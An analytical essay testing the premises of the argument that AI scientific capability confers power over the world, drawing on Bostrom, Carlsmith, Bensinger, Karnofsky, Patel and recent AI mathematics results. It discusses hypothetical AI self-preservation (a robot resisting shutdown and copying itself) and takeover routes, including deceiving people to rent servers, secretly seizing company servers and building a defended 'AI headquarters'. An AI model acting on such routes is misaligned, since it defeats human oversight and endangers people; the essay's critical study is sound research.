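# Whether scientific capability gives an AI system power whatever its goals

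## The claim, its terms and its premises

Some researchers hold that an artificial intelligence (AI) system able to do serious science and engineering would, for that reason alone, have the means to achieve almost any goal. The claim comes from the study of risks from advanced AI, where it is part of a larger argument that people could lose control of such systems. It does not assume that the system is hostile or depend on knowing its goals. Researchers who make the claim reason from what science has let people do to their surroundings to what the same ability would let a machine do.

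Two AI scientists of equal ability could have very different goals and still do much of the same work. Suppose one aims to cure a disease and the other to make as many paperclips as possible, the field's stock example of a goal that no person would share. Both need energy, computing power and precise instruments, and both would gain from cheaper manufacturing and from robots that can run a laboratory or a factory overnight. If one can design a better catalyst, so can the other, because the design depends on chemistry and not on what the catalyst is for. *Instrumental convergence*, an article on the AI safety website Arbital, makes a similar point with diamonds in place of the disease. A diamond may contain no iron, but the best way to move energy around a diamond factory is probably also the best way to move it around a paperclip factory.

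Through their science alone, then, the two systems can do whatever their discoveries make possible, and those possibilities are much the same for both. It is less obvious how many there are and how many of them a machine could act on.

### Terms

The argument needs careful definitions, because careless ones make its conclusion true by definition. Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster who writes about AI, gives an example in *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power* (2026). He had defined intelligence as the ability to achieve one's goals across a wide range of domains. Someone pointed out to him that this would make Donald Trump the most intelligent person in the world, with Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin close behind. On that definition anyone with power counts as intelligent, so we learn nothing from being told that intelligence brings power.

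Scientific capability, a narrower notion, is the ability to make discoveries and develop working technologies across many fields, beyond recalling known results. An observer can check whether a system has it without first assessing the system's influence.

Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on AI risk, proposed a threshold for this kind of ability, which he calls "STEM-level AGI". STEM stands for science, technology, engineering and mathematics, and AGI for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI whose abilities are not confined to a few tasks. *An artificially structured argument for expecting AGI ruin* (Bensinger, 2023) defines such a system as one with the basic mental machinery to reason about all the hard sciences at least as well as humans do. A system could have this machinery and still be bad at physics because it had never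 learned any, as is true of many clever people. Bensinger admits that "basic mental machinery" is vague and offers a fallback definition that is easier to test, which is AI that can match smart humans in one hard science, across all the work that scientists do in that field. He expects any system that good to generalize to the other sciences. If he is wrong, a system that was superb at chemistry and nothing else would meet the fallback definition but not the original.

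A final goal is something an agent pursues for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is something it pursues as a means to something else. For the paperclip maker, paperclips are the final goal and steel is an instrumental one. A system is goal-directed if we can describe it well as choosing actions for their expected effect on outcomes. None of these definitions requires consciousness or feelings.

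Power means the ability to change how likely different outcomes in the world are. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, defines it instead as roughly whatever helps a wide variety of agents pursue a wide variety of objectives. The argument has to establish, among other things, that power is useful for most goals. Carlsmith's usage is reasonable, but it makes this true by definition, whereas the first definition leaves it open.

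Authority is power that rests on other people's willingness to obey, trust or cooperate. A head of government has a great deal of it without needing scientific knowledge. Patel thinks most power in the real world is of this kind, and remarks that "The physicists are not running the world." Power-seeking means acting to gain or keep power. Such attempts can fail, and a system can also have power without seeking it.

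### Where the argument comes from

The early versions started from goals and said little about science. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would share certain "drives", meaning tendencies that will be present unless someone deliberately counteracts them. His example was a chess-playing robot. In a 2008 lecture, transcribed as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), he said that unless its designers took great care, the robot would resist being switched off, because a robot that is off plays no chess. It would also try to copy itself onto other machines and acquire resources, since space, time, matter and free energy help with almost every goal. Omohundro counted as intelligent any system that tries to accomplish a goal through the actions most likely to accomplish it, so his argument assumed from the beginning that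 the robot was goal-directed.

Four years later the philosopher Nick Bostrom, then at Oxford, put the idea into the form that most later writers use. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, defends two theses. The orthogonality thesis holds that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal. A highly intelligent machine could care only about counting the grains of sand on one island, or calculating the digits of pi. By intelligence Bostrom means skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends. A machine could have this skill and still lack whatever else full rationality requires, so the thesis could hold even if, as some philosophers claim, a fully rational mind would grasp moral truth and be moved by it. The thesis is about what is possible in principle and does not imply that all goals are equally likely, or equally easy to build into a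 machine. Bostrom also allows for a few odd exceptions, such as a mind that urgently wants to be stupid.

His other thesis is instrumental convergence, which holds that a few instrumental goals serve a very wide range of final goals. Bostrom discusses five: staying in existence, keeping one's final goals unchanged, thinking better, having better technology, and having more resources. The list is especially relevant to a system that is good at science, because science produces better technology, and better technology makes resources easier to get.

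In a report written at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, Carlsmith lists "advanced capability" as one of his conditions for a dangerous system. A system meets it by outperforming the best humans at some set of tasks that, when done at an advanced level, grant significant power in today's world. He includes scientific research and engineering among those tasks, alongside strategy, hacking and persuasion. The condition therefore assumes the link from science to power. Carlsmith adds two conditions that he keeps separate from ability. The system must make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives, and its model of the world must be good enough to show what gaining power would bring. AlphaGo, the program that plays the board game Go, plans in this sense, but it models only the game. A text generator that writes an excellent business plan on request, but has no objective of its own that the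 plan serves, is not planning in Carlsmith's sense.

In MIRI's *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin*, written in April 2023, Bensinger says that when he calls general intelligence powerful, he largely means that science is powerful. He says that having all the sciences at once is worth far more than the sum of them. The sciences help one another, and one new insight can make possible dozens that depended on it. Human brains can do astrophysics although evolution never selected them for it, which suggests to him that a single kind of ability makes all these fields possible. He summarises his worry by saying that AI will probably far exceed human ability in STEM and that this confers a decisive advantage. He places the danger more in the plans that achieve very hard things than in the character of whoever carries them out. He wrote his other post, which contains the definitions, after the philosopher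 David Chalmers asked for a version of the case with explicit premises and a conclusion.

### Having power and seeking it

Two claims appear throughout this literature, and writers often treat them as one. The capacity claim is that a system with enough scientific capability has the power to achieve almost any goal it might have. The behaviour claim is that such a system will try to get more power.

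Bostrom's statement of instrumental convergence moves from a claim about usefulness to a claim about conduct. It says that certain things would raise an agent's chances of achieving its goal, for a wide range of goals and situations, and that intelligent agents are therefore likely to pursue them. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), the philosopher David Thorstad calls the first claim "Goal Realization" and the second "Goal Pursuit". He distinguishes both from a much stronger claim, "Catastrophic Goal Pursuit", on which agents would pursue power so far that success would permanently disempower humanity. An agent with several goals need not sacrifice all the others to the one that power would serve. Thorstad says that money would help him with many of his goals, for example, but that he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about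 other people and the rule of law.

I think this objection is good, but it applies only to the behaviour claim. Thorstad's scruples stop him from robbing the bank without affecting his ability to rob it.

A story by Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, which Thorstad quotes, shows the same split between having a power and using it. People ask a future AI system to cure cancer as fast as possible, and within weeks it has induced tumours in every living human being so that it can test millions of compounds at once. Thorstad described the case to GPT-4o, a language model he calls far from the best, and asked whether it would do this. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. The exchange is some evidence that language models grasp the unstated limits on an instruction, but weak evidence about how they would act, since a chat model with no laboratory gives nothing up by declining.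 It also doesn't affect the claim about capacity, because a system that could run Russell's trial would have that power whether or not it used it.

Showing that something helps with a goal does not show that an agent will pursue it, because there may be a better way. Arbital gives the example of a $20,000 plane ticket, which will get a traveller to San Francisco but isn't worth buying when someone else sells one for $400. The price matters less for the capacity claim, because someone who already holds the expensive ticket can fly.

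The capacity claim matters even if an AI system never seeks power. Carlsmith argues that systems which do not seek power can still do a lot of harm, but only as much as their existing power allows, and that people can contain this harm more easily. He compares such systems to nuclear contamination, which is hard to clean up but does not try to spread. This is reassuring only if the power a system already has is small, and if the capacity claim is true, a very able AI scientist would start with a great deal of power.

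### The five premises

The argument has five steps:

1. Scientific ability yields new technology.
2. Technology yields control over resources and people.
3. Control serves nearly any goal.
4. Few goals undermine the power of the system that has them.
5. Capability may grow too fast for developers to leave alignment until later.

Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend, without harmful aims of its own. Premises 1 to 4 make up the capacity claim, and premise 5 adds a deadline. Concluding from these premises that the system will seek power would require further assumptions, including the one Thorstad flags, that having and optimizing goals is a good model of how artificial agents work.

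Even a brilliant AI system would fail to turn its ability into technology if slow experiments, scarce materials and official permissions set the pace in most fields, so that better thinking saved little time. Bensinger quotes the opposite view from comments on Carlsmith's report, that the difficulty of building molecular machines very likely lies only in the thinking, partly because anyone with an internet connection can hire people to do the physical work. If AI systems reasoned far better than human scientists for years but working devices appeared no faster, that would refute premise 1.

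Some cases count against the step from technology to control. Carlsmith notes that chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but have never controlled the fate of mice. Patel gives the example of Richard Trevithick, who invented the high-pressure steam engine and died in poverty. If control reliably goes to whoever has the authority to own or command an invention, and the inventor gets none, premise 2 is false. But Patel also says that Britain had many people like Trevithick, and that this helped it set up a global empire. An AI system that can run as many copies at once looks more like a country full of inventors than a single inventor, so the comparison with Britain seems to fit it better.

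Premise 3 would be false if more control brought no benefit for a large class of ordinary goals. Bostrom partly concedes this. He accepts that new technology takes resources to obtain and effort to learn, and that agents may do better not to pursue more resources if they face rivals of similar strength or lack easy ways to gather them. But most of these are reasons not to acquire power, and they tell us less about whether power is useful to a system that already has it. The philosopher Christian Tarsney raises a different difficulty in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025). Using a formal definition of power, he finds that we cannot always rank an agent's options by how much power they offer unless we know something about its final goals. He still concludes that there is at least some truth in the idea that power is a convergent goal, and that the idea is more predictive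 for agents with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power.

The difficulty with premise 4 is how to count goals. Perhaps only a tiny share of all possible goals would weaken a capable system, as the wish to be stupid would. But developers do not pick goals at random, and if training mostly produced goals from that tiny share, the premise would be true but of no practical use. Arbital accepts that convergence is a claim about the range of possible agents, not a prediction of what a particular laboratory will build. Restraint alone would not count against the premise. A system that refuses to act without people's consent may leave its power unused, but a goal undermines power only if it makes the system less able.

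Premise 5 is about time. Bensinger expects that people will very probably bring about their own extinction within five years of the invention of STEM-level AGI, which he dates from the moment a developer correctly recognizes that it could build such a system within a year. He says that with decades to work on such systems, people would have far more time to try things, fail, learn and make policy. The premise would be false if systems stayed for a long time at a level where they do useful science and pose little danger, or if the alignment methods that work on weak systems kept working on strong ones. Bensinger lists the first possibility among those that would defeat his argument. Carlsmith puts less weight than some on a very rapid escalation, yet he still estimated the chance of an existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070 at about 5% in 2021 and above 10% a year later. So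 the capacity claim could still be true, and much of the worry justified, if the transition were slow.

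## From scientific ability to new technology

Developing new technology takes thinking, and usually also experiments, materials and waiting. If an AI system improves only the thinking, the time it saves depends on how much of the work is thinking. Bensinger and his MIRI colleague Nate Soares believe that thinking makes up a very large share of it.

### The case that thinking is the bottleneck

In his list of basic reasons for MIRI, Bensinger explains why he doubts that human science is anywhere near a ceiling. People can barely multiply two modest numbers in their heads, while a machine could in principle hold thousands of mathematical structures in working memory and notice connections that no person would see. Human reasoning is full of biases, and scientists have often taken decades to make technically simple advances. Evolution didn't design the brain for mathematics and physics, but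 engineers can design an AI system for them and give it more computing power. Training a system also takes far more computing power than running it, so a developer who has trained one AI scientist can probably run many.

He argues that any one of these advantages might take AI past human scientists. For AI to reach the human level and stay there while society adapted, all of them would have to be small. He cites the board game Go, where programs went within a year from losing to the weakest professionals to beating the strongest. He admits that the example is not representative, and it does favor his argument, because a Go program knows the rules completely and can play millions of practice games without waiting for anything in the outside world.

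Most of these reasons concern how good a thinker could be. Only the slow but simple advances bear directly on a separate question, how much new technology better thinking alone could produce. If scientists had the data and equipment for an advance decades before anyone made it, then they lacked only the insight. Historians notice these cases because nothing else stood in the way, so it is hard to know how typical they are.

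Soares argues in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* that molecular machines are hard to build only because the thinking is hard, a view Bensinger quotes. Part of his evidence is that cells already contain ribosomes, tiny machines that assemble proteins. Ribosomes are abundant, and he thinks they look general enough to let any mind that has mastered protein folding build the whole range of molecular machines. He also points to trees and viruses, which show that matter can be structured with molecular precision, and to the many physical effects, such as electricity and nuclear fission, that people could exploit once they understood them.

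Soares adds that understanding has threshold effects. Working out 90% of how a molecular machine will behave does not produce 90% of the intended effect, and may produce nothing that works. Larger amounts of weaker thinking may not make up the difference. He says he could do a lot with 100,000 hours of work by trained software engineers that he could not do with a million hours by six-year-olds.

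Carlsmith found the example of the six-year-olds more convincing than the example of the 90% finished design. He replied that there is also a sharp line between machines that fly and machines that don't, yet aircraft improved gradually. The first powered flights, in 1903, covered a few hundred feet, and it took time to reach the roughly 1,600 miles needed to cross the Atlantic. Soares answered that a 90% finished design for a protein factory would let its owner do a lot of impressive things, but it would not do 90% of the job Soares had in mind, which was to end the danger from AI for good.

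That answer narrows the disagreement considerably. Whether a threshold matters depends on both the goal and the technology. A system that wants somewhat cheaper energy gains from each improvement to a solar cell, whereas a system whose plan requires one specific machine gains little until the machine works. Carlsmith also remarked that stories in which an AI system gains a decisive advantage get harder to tell without molecular machines, biotechnology or unlimited hacking. Much of the case that thinking is the bottleneck therefore depends on a few technologies that nobody has built. The ribosome shows that useful machinery exists, but we can't infer from it how many failed attempts separate a good theory from a working design.

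### What thinking cannot remove

Some experiments take as long as the process they measure. If a drug is meant to prevent a disease over five years, a direct test takes five years, however clever the experimenter. To check that a metal part can survive ten million cycles of stress, engineers have to put it through all of them or use a faster test that earlier experiments have shown to be reliable. Materials can also be scarce, as can particle accelerators, research reactors and patients with a rare illness.

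Missing data is a different kind of limit. If two theories fit every observation so far but predict different results for the next one, reasoning about the old observations can't settle which is right. A better scientist can pick the most informative experiment, and may find the answer in old records that others overlooked, but if nobody has measured the relevant quantity, someone has to measure it.

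Chaotic systems are harder still, because even excellent data stops being useful after a while. Jeffrey Heninger and Aysja Johnson of AI Impacts, a group that studies how AI may develop, make this argument in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*. In a chaotic system, small uncertainties grow exponentially. Suppose the initial error is δ, it grows at rate λ, and the forecast becomes useless once the error reaches Δ. The forecast then lasts for a time

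T = (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ)

and because of the logarithm, precision buys less and less. If errors grow tenfold every three days, instruments that are ten times as precise add three days to the forecast, and instruments that are a thousand times as precise add only nine. Detailed weather simulations become worse than historical averages after about ten days, according to Heninger and Johnson. They add that no instrument could remove the error altogether, since quantum mechanics guarantees some uncertainty at the scale of atoms, and chaos can amplify it until it changes events that people can see.

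Commenters on the post objected that intelligence is useful for more than prediction. People cannot forecast the weather a month ahead, but they can build roofs to protect themselves from it. A good pinball player keeps the ball in the parts of the table where the player can still control it with the flippers. One commenter pointed out that sensitivity to small influences makes a chaotic system easy to steer, at least for someone who can measure it well and keep adjusting.

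These replies work well for engineering, where the designer chooses the system. Engineers generally prefer bridges whose behaviour does not depend on tiny differences in the wind, and a superhuman engineer would presumably do the same. The replies are weaker for systems nobody chose, such as a living body or an ecosystem. Heninger and Johnson report that single neurons and small networks of neurons can behave chaotically, although they leave open how far this is true of the whole brain. Steering also requires sensors and some means of acting on the system, and it stops if the connection is lost. So chaos does little to show that an AI system could not invent things, but it does rule out a system that could work everything out in advance and never need to make further observations.

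### How much time faster thinking saves

Take a project that lasts 100 days, of which 60 go on thinking and 40 on laboratory work that has to wait for the thinking. An AI system that thinks 100 times as fast finishes the thinking in 0.6 days. The laboratory still needs its 40, so the project takes 40.6 days, or about 41% of the original time. If the thinking took no time at all, the project would still take 40 days. Programmers know this as Amdahl's law. When a share p of the work becomes s times as fast, the total time falls to

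(1 − p) + p/s

of what it was. With p at 0.6, no value of s makes the project more than two and a half times as fast.

The usual reply is that better thinking also reduces the laboratory work. A good theory lets a chemist try ten compounds instead of a thousand, and a simulation can eliminate most of the ten. If the AI system needs only a quarter of the experiments, the project takes 10.6 days, which is more than nine times as fast as before. Making the thinking a further 100 times faster would save little more than half a day. If this is right, a superb AI scientist would be valuable mainly for identifying which experiments to skip.

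The reply fails where the simulation depends on something nobody has measured or understood. A program can calculate the consequences of known laws, but if the mechanism of a disease is unknown, it is simulating a guess. Soares describes a subtler failure, in which a developer trains a model to predict the position of every atom in a protein and scores it on its average error. Most of those atoms are jostling about in the middle of the molecule, where their exact positions make no difference to the design. The few that matter are where the protein acts, and the model could score well overall and still be wrong about them. Soares uses the example to argue that an AI system must focus its thinking on the relevant questions. It is also a reason to keep testing, because an engineer cannot tell from the average score whether the model got the important atoms right.

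Some final test is usually also needed. Aircraft makers simulate extensively but still fly the prototype. The ten remaining days of laboratory work in the example might all be such a test, in which case further improvements in theory would not shorten the project much.

Running many projects at once partly makes up for slow experiments. A thousand projects that each take 40 days can produce a thousand results in 40 days if there are enough laboratories, technicians and materials. An AI system that could run a thousand copies of itself could do the thinking for all of them. Its output of new technology would then depend on how much equipment it could use, setting aside whether anyone would let it. Slow experiments therefore do not refute the premise, but they make it conditional on access to physical resources, which scientific ability alone does not provide.

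### Mathematics, where almost all the work is thinking

Mathematicians rarely wait for experiments, so if thinking is the bottleneck in any field, it should be in mathematics. AI has advanced very quickly there. In *AI in math*, the research group Epoch AI reports that 4% of new mathematics preprints (papers posted before peer review) acknowledged the use of AI in April 2026, and 25% did by August. About 6% credited AI with a substantial contribution to the research.

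Epoch also ran a controlled test of five AI models on unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős (Epoch AI, 2026, *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős*). Thomas Bloom, who maintains a catalogue of Erdős's problems, picked the 68 he thought most significant and difficult, about a tenth of those still unsolved. Each model had one attempt at each problem, with $300 of computing and 72 hours of working time, and had to write its proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two problems and the other four models solved none. Astra brought its total to five in further attempts with larger budgets and varied set-ups. The computing for all the attempts cost more than $220,000.

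The Lean requirement makes this harder than ordinary mathematics, because a model could find a correct argument and still fail the test if it couldn't express that argument in Lean. Earlier in the year, an OpenAI model settled another Erdős problem with an 18-page proof. A later translation into Lean took 1.2 million lines of code, mainly because Lean's library lacked a deep result that the proof relied on.

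By 29 October, 17 of the 68 had been solved, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). This figure is not comparable with Astra's two, because it counts solutions by any human or machine, at any cost. Many of the solutions arrived together on 6 October, when OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model under the heading *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. According to OpenAI's account in Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model*, the manuscripts cover 372 families of results, and the average result took computing equivalent to about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, a version of the company's chatbot. OpenAI had given the model roughly 4,000 problems, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. These figures do not give a success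 rate, because the company published only the results it judged significant.

Nobody yet knows how many of the results are right. A sign error broke an argument in one manuscript and a construction that two others borrowed from it, and OpenAI withdrew all three within a day of their release, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). The company revised 14 more, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*. About 42% of the main results come with a Lean proof. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but he expects some to contain errors that may be serious. He worries most about the results without Lean proofs, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos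 matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). OpenAI says that it got nearly every paper from one prompt to one AI agent. Sutherland would treat that claim as unverified until outsiders can use the model and repeat the work, according to Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*.

News reports disagree about whether OpenAI's advisory group of mathematicians confirmed the results. Engadget wrote that it had, while International Business Times reported that the group had not endorsed them. The latter account seems safer to accept, given how soon the corrections began.

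Even a Lean proof needs some checking by people. On 26 October OpenAI announced that its model had proved the existence of Yang–Mills theory, the set of equations that physicists use for three of the four fundamental forces. Roughly, this means that the equations define a consistent theory, which physicists had long assumed but mathematicians had not proved. A committee of five physicists examined the proof. Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) explain in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* that a computer can decide whether such a proof is valid, but the hard part is deciding whether the theorem is the one OpenAI announced. The company's first version of the theorem was slightly too weak. The committee wrote stronger tests, and the proof passed them.

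OpenAI presented the result as part of a solution to one of the Millennium Prize problems, which carry a million dollars each. Peter Woit, a mathematical physicist at Columbia University, objects. In *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, he quotes the official statement of the problem, which excludes existence proofs of this weak kind unless they also establish further properties of the theory. He maintained his objection in *The Shepherds Release the Flock*, after the committee had released the rest of OpenAI's material in late November. A computer check of the proof cannot settle his objection, because he is disputing how much the theorem establishes.

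### From a proof to something that works

Even if all of these proofs are sound, they may not lead to new technology. Edward Witten, who helped write the official Yang–Mills problem, calls OpenAI's result a very important milestone but doubts that it will change how physicists work, according to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*. Physicists already trust the theory because its predictions match experiments extremely well, so proving that it is reliable does not enable anyone to build much that they could not build before.

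The Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, come closer to practical use. OpenAI announced in September that its model had solved the Millennium problem about them. The company says the model took about 88 hours to find the solution and 17 more to formalize and verify it. Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, says that understanding the equations better could lead to better models of turbulence and of the lift on aircraft. But NPR reported in *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) that mathematicians believe the 166-page proof is correct but have learned very little from it so far. A team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge then found that the version formalized in Lean does not correspond to the written paper. Hansen thinks the Lean version probably solves the problem too, so there may be two different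 proofs, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*.

The same article describes a result with a more direct link to technology, a claimed disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis. Computer scientists had long assumed that this hypothesis was true. It limits how fast any algorithm can solve a certain kind of problem, and it has consequences for fields from databases to computational biology. OpenAI says the disproof reopens questions about how quickly computers could do such tasks. However, knowing that a limit is false is not the same as having a fast algorithm, and experts have only begun to work out what the result means.

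Human understanding may matter less here than it seems, because the premise is about what the AI system can do, and a system might build on its own proof without any person following it. There are small signs that AI can work with results of this kind. Woit notes that within hours of the release of the Yang–Mills Lean code, other groups had started using AI agents to turn it into readable explanations. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* says that the Erdős result from earlier in the year has already led to further developments in both fields, though the company is not a neutral judge. None of this is yet a working device or process, but a few weeks is a very short time to expect one.

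### Open-ended research and biology

A mathematician who proves a stated conjecture knows when the work is finished. Most research is less clear-cut, since the researcher must also decide what to try and whether the outcome means anything. OpenAI's model may already do a little of this. Some questions in the October manuscripts were very specific or went against what experts believed. Several mathematicians doubted that anyone at the company would have thought of them, and suggested that the model comes up with problems itself. OpenAI did not respond when Scientific American asked about this, according to Infobae. Machine learning research would be a good test of the other skills research requires, because its experiments run on computers. If AI agents failed there, slow laboratories and scarce materials would be an unlikely explanation, and the weakness would probably be in the agents' thinking.

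*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) reports a randomized trial of whether AI helps people with practical work in biology. Among 153 novices, it found no significant difference in performance between those who had help from large language models and those who did not. This result does not exclude a modest benefit, and the models were more than a year old by the autumn of 2026. The trial also tested assisted beginners, whereas the premise concerns an AI system that does the science itself. Soares suggests that such a system could hire people for the physical work, and the trial is relevant because it indicates that good advice does not quickly replace practical skill. But an AI system with money to spend would presumably hire professionals, who already have that skill.

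## From new technology to control over resources and people

Designing a better battery does not give an AI system ownership of a mine, a factory or a power line. Somebody has to pay for these, build them and get permission to run them. The second premise is that a system with enough new technology could get them anyway, or could do without the permission.

### Routes from invention to control

Money is the simplest route. Bales's *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* gives money as an example of power because it helps with a wide range of objectives. An inventor can sell a product or license a design and use the income to buy what else is needed, such as laboratory time, lawyers or more computers. A comment on the post *Intelligence Is Not Magic, But Your Threshold For "Magic" Is Pretty Low* argues that an AI system running a company could hire people for any skill it lacked, so gaps in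 its abilities would matter much less.

Software cannot normally open a bank account or sign a lease in its own name. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a post on his blog Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky suggests two ways around this. The system could persuade, deceive or threaten people into renting property and servers on its behalf. It could also pose as an ordinary customer, since renting server time rarely requires anyone to turn up in person. Both methods depend on people cooperating or failing to notice.

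Control can also come from running something that other people cannot easily do without. In *ASI existential risk*, the scientist Michael Nielsen (2025) thinks it would be hard to turn off Facebook or X even if they did society more harm than good, because society depends on them and powerful interests want them to continue. (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence, AI that outperforms people at virtually every mental task.) Karnofsky expects AI to spread through the economy because it is profitable, until AI systems operate large numbers of robots and perhaps weapons. Such systems would be difficult to remove and could do great damage by stopping work. It is less clear that they could make people do anything new. For example, the operators of an electricity grid can black out a city, but that does not let them decide how the city spends its budget.

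Military technology matters most to the argument because it could let AI systems take control without anyone's consent. Karnofsky mentions biological weapons, mass-produced robots and hacking into computer systems to disable other people's equipment. He also describes how a large number of hostile AI systems might come to build the weapons they had designed. They would first need property where they could run servers and factories without interference, which he calls an "AI headquarters". They could acquire it through human allies, or take over a company's servers and make it look as if ordinary work were continuing. Then they would expand it with their earnings until countries hesitated to attack it, as they hesitate to attack many small countries today.

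Karnofsky calls this speculative, and the early steps are the weakest. Until the headquarters can defend itself, the plan depends on secrecy and human help, and one suspicious bank or electricity supplier might expose it. Attacks on computer systems avoid some of this difficulty because they need no factory, but disabling an army's equipment would not give the AI system an army of its own.

### How many copies could work at once

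Karnofsky's main argument does not require the AI systems to be cleverer than people. He supposes that a developer has trained one system that can do roughly anything a person could do while working remotely from a computer. If the developer then spends as much computing on running copies as it spent on training, the number of copies is

N = C / (r × t)

where C is the number of arithmetic operations used in training, r is the number per second that one copy needs, and t is how long the copies run. Karnofsky takes C to be 10³⁰ and r to be 10¹⁴. Dividing one by the other gives 10¹⁶ seconds of work, or about 300 million years. The developer could therefore run about 300 million copies for a year. That is roughly 6% of the world's working-age population, more than a thousand times the staff of Google and more than a hundred times the personnel of the US armed forces.

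The hardware might run more copies than the formula gives, because the formula counts only a set amount of computing. If training took three months, the same machines could perform four times as many operations in a year, enough for about 1.2 billion copies. Karnofsky also expects the copies to earn money, rent more machines and find more efficient ways to run themselves. In the interview *Carl Shulman on Dwarkesh Podcast June 2023* (2023), the researcher Carl Shulman says that anyone who has the software can copy it freely, but that somebody has to pay for the hardware each additional copy needs, which limits this growth.

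Karnofsky adapted his inputs from "biological anchors", a report by Ajeya Cotra that estimates how much computing human-level AI would need. He assumes that running each copy takes a tenth of the computing power in that report's central estimate. If we use the central estimate instead and change nothing else, the number of copies falls from 300 million to 30 million. He says that using all the report's central assumptions would give a larger number than his, because they also imply a much larger training run at a later date.

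Some of the inputs now look outdated. Karnofsky assumed that human-level AI would arrive around 2036, which he considered fairly soon. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, written by a forecasting group in 2025, predicts that AI will begin to improve itself in a runaway loop within two to ten years, before 2036. An earlier arrival would lower the estimated number of copies. Karnofsky's figure for training computation is already about ten times what Cotra's report expected to be available in 2036, and a developer who succeeded sooner would probably have used less. If 10²⁸ operations were enough, the same formula would give three million copies, which is still a very large research staff but far smaller than the population of a continent.

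Karnofsky's assumption that each copy takes a fixed amount of computing to run is also out of date. Current systems can do better on hard problems when given more computing, as GPT-6 Astra did when Epoch AI gave it larger computing budgets for the Erdős problems. The same hardware can therefore run many copies doing easy work or far fewer doing hard work. Karnofsky also assumed a system with roughly the full range of human mental skills, but current systems are much better at some kinds of work than others. Millions of copies of an excellent mathematician would transform mathematics without replacing a country's workforce.

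Even the full 300 million would not have control just by existing, since the world has about five billion people of working age and most of them have very little power. Karnofsky argues that the AI systems' numbers would give them power by assuming that they coordinate against people, and he explicitly sets aside why they would. He uses the same assumption to answer the objection that no one system could dominate because many companies and governments will have AI. Having different owners would not prevent domination if the systems all worked together, but the objection stands if they serve their owners' competing interests.

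### Authority and the spread of technology

Patel's remark that physicists do not run the world is part of a longer argument that most power rests on authority. He thinks games such as Go and Diplomacy have misled people, because their designers made them to isolate and reward strategic reasoning. Donald Trump, by contrast, is powerful because he heads a government that hundreds of millions of people consider legitimate, and no amount of personal cleverness would replace that. Patel accepts that an AI system could have any skills and drives a politician has. But he argues that developers are making AI smarter by training it on tasks such as coding, and that this kind of ability is not strongly correlated with power.

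The history of the atomic bomb fits this account well. Nielsen recounts that Admiral William Leahy, one of President Truman's most senior military advisers, told Truman that the bomb would never go off, and claimed to speak as an expert in explosives. The physicists were right that it would work, but that did not give them command of the weapon, and it was Truman who decided how to use it.

Even if the objection holds, the bomb made the United States far more powerful, and Patel accepts that scientific capability can give groups power. He cites the economist Garett Jones, who argues that a person's IQ is only modestly related to their income, but a nation's average IQ is strongly related to how well the nation does, because smarter societies save more and cooperate better. The comparison between nations is weak evidence, since richer countries can also afford better schools and nutrition,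 which raise test scores. But Patel's example of Trevithick, a poor inventor whose country gained from having many like him, does not depend on IQ. Patel concludes that automated firms will outcompete everyone else in ordinary capitalist ways, which he finds more likely than a single AI system outthinking everyone.

The writer David Chapman disputes the common argument that humans dominate chimpanzees because humans are more intelligent, and that a more intelligent machine would therefore dominate humans. He points out that humans were no more powerful than chimpanzees for hundreds of thousands of years. Technologies that greatly increased human power began to accumulate only a few thousand years ago, apparently because of cultural evolution. The Industrial Revolution brought another dramatic increase, almost certainly not because people were born more intelligent.

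Chapman's argument is a serious problem for anyone who thinks that raw intelligence is enough, but it comes closer to supporting the second premise. In his history, human power grew as technology accumulated, as we would expect if the premise were true. His argument counts more heavily against the step from intelligence to technology. Even there, an important difference between an AI system and an early human is that the AI learns from a large part of what people have written down, so it does not have to wait for a culture to accumulate that knowledge. It would still lack the workshops, supply chains and laws that developed alongside the knowledge.

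In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor distinguish an AI system's capability from its power, which they define as the ability to modify its environment. The blogger dkalish argues in *Existential and/or Normal Technology* that one of the essay's diagrams shows their main disagreement with other researchers. People who expect superintelligence assume almost automatically that more capable systems are more powerful, while Narayanan and Kapoor do not. They think institutions, incentives and regulations determine how much a system can do. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they add that many of these limits lie outside the system, so it could not remove them by improving its own design. They also think human ability depends more on tools than on biology. Since AI is one of those tools, better AI often makes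 its human rivals more able as well.

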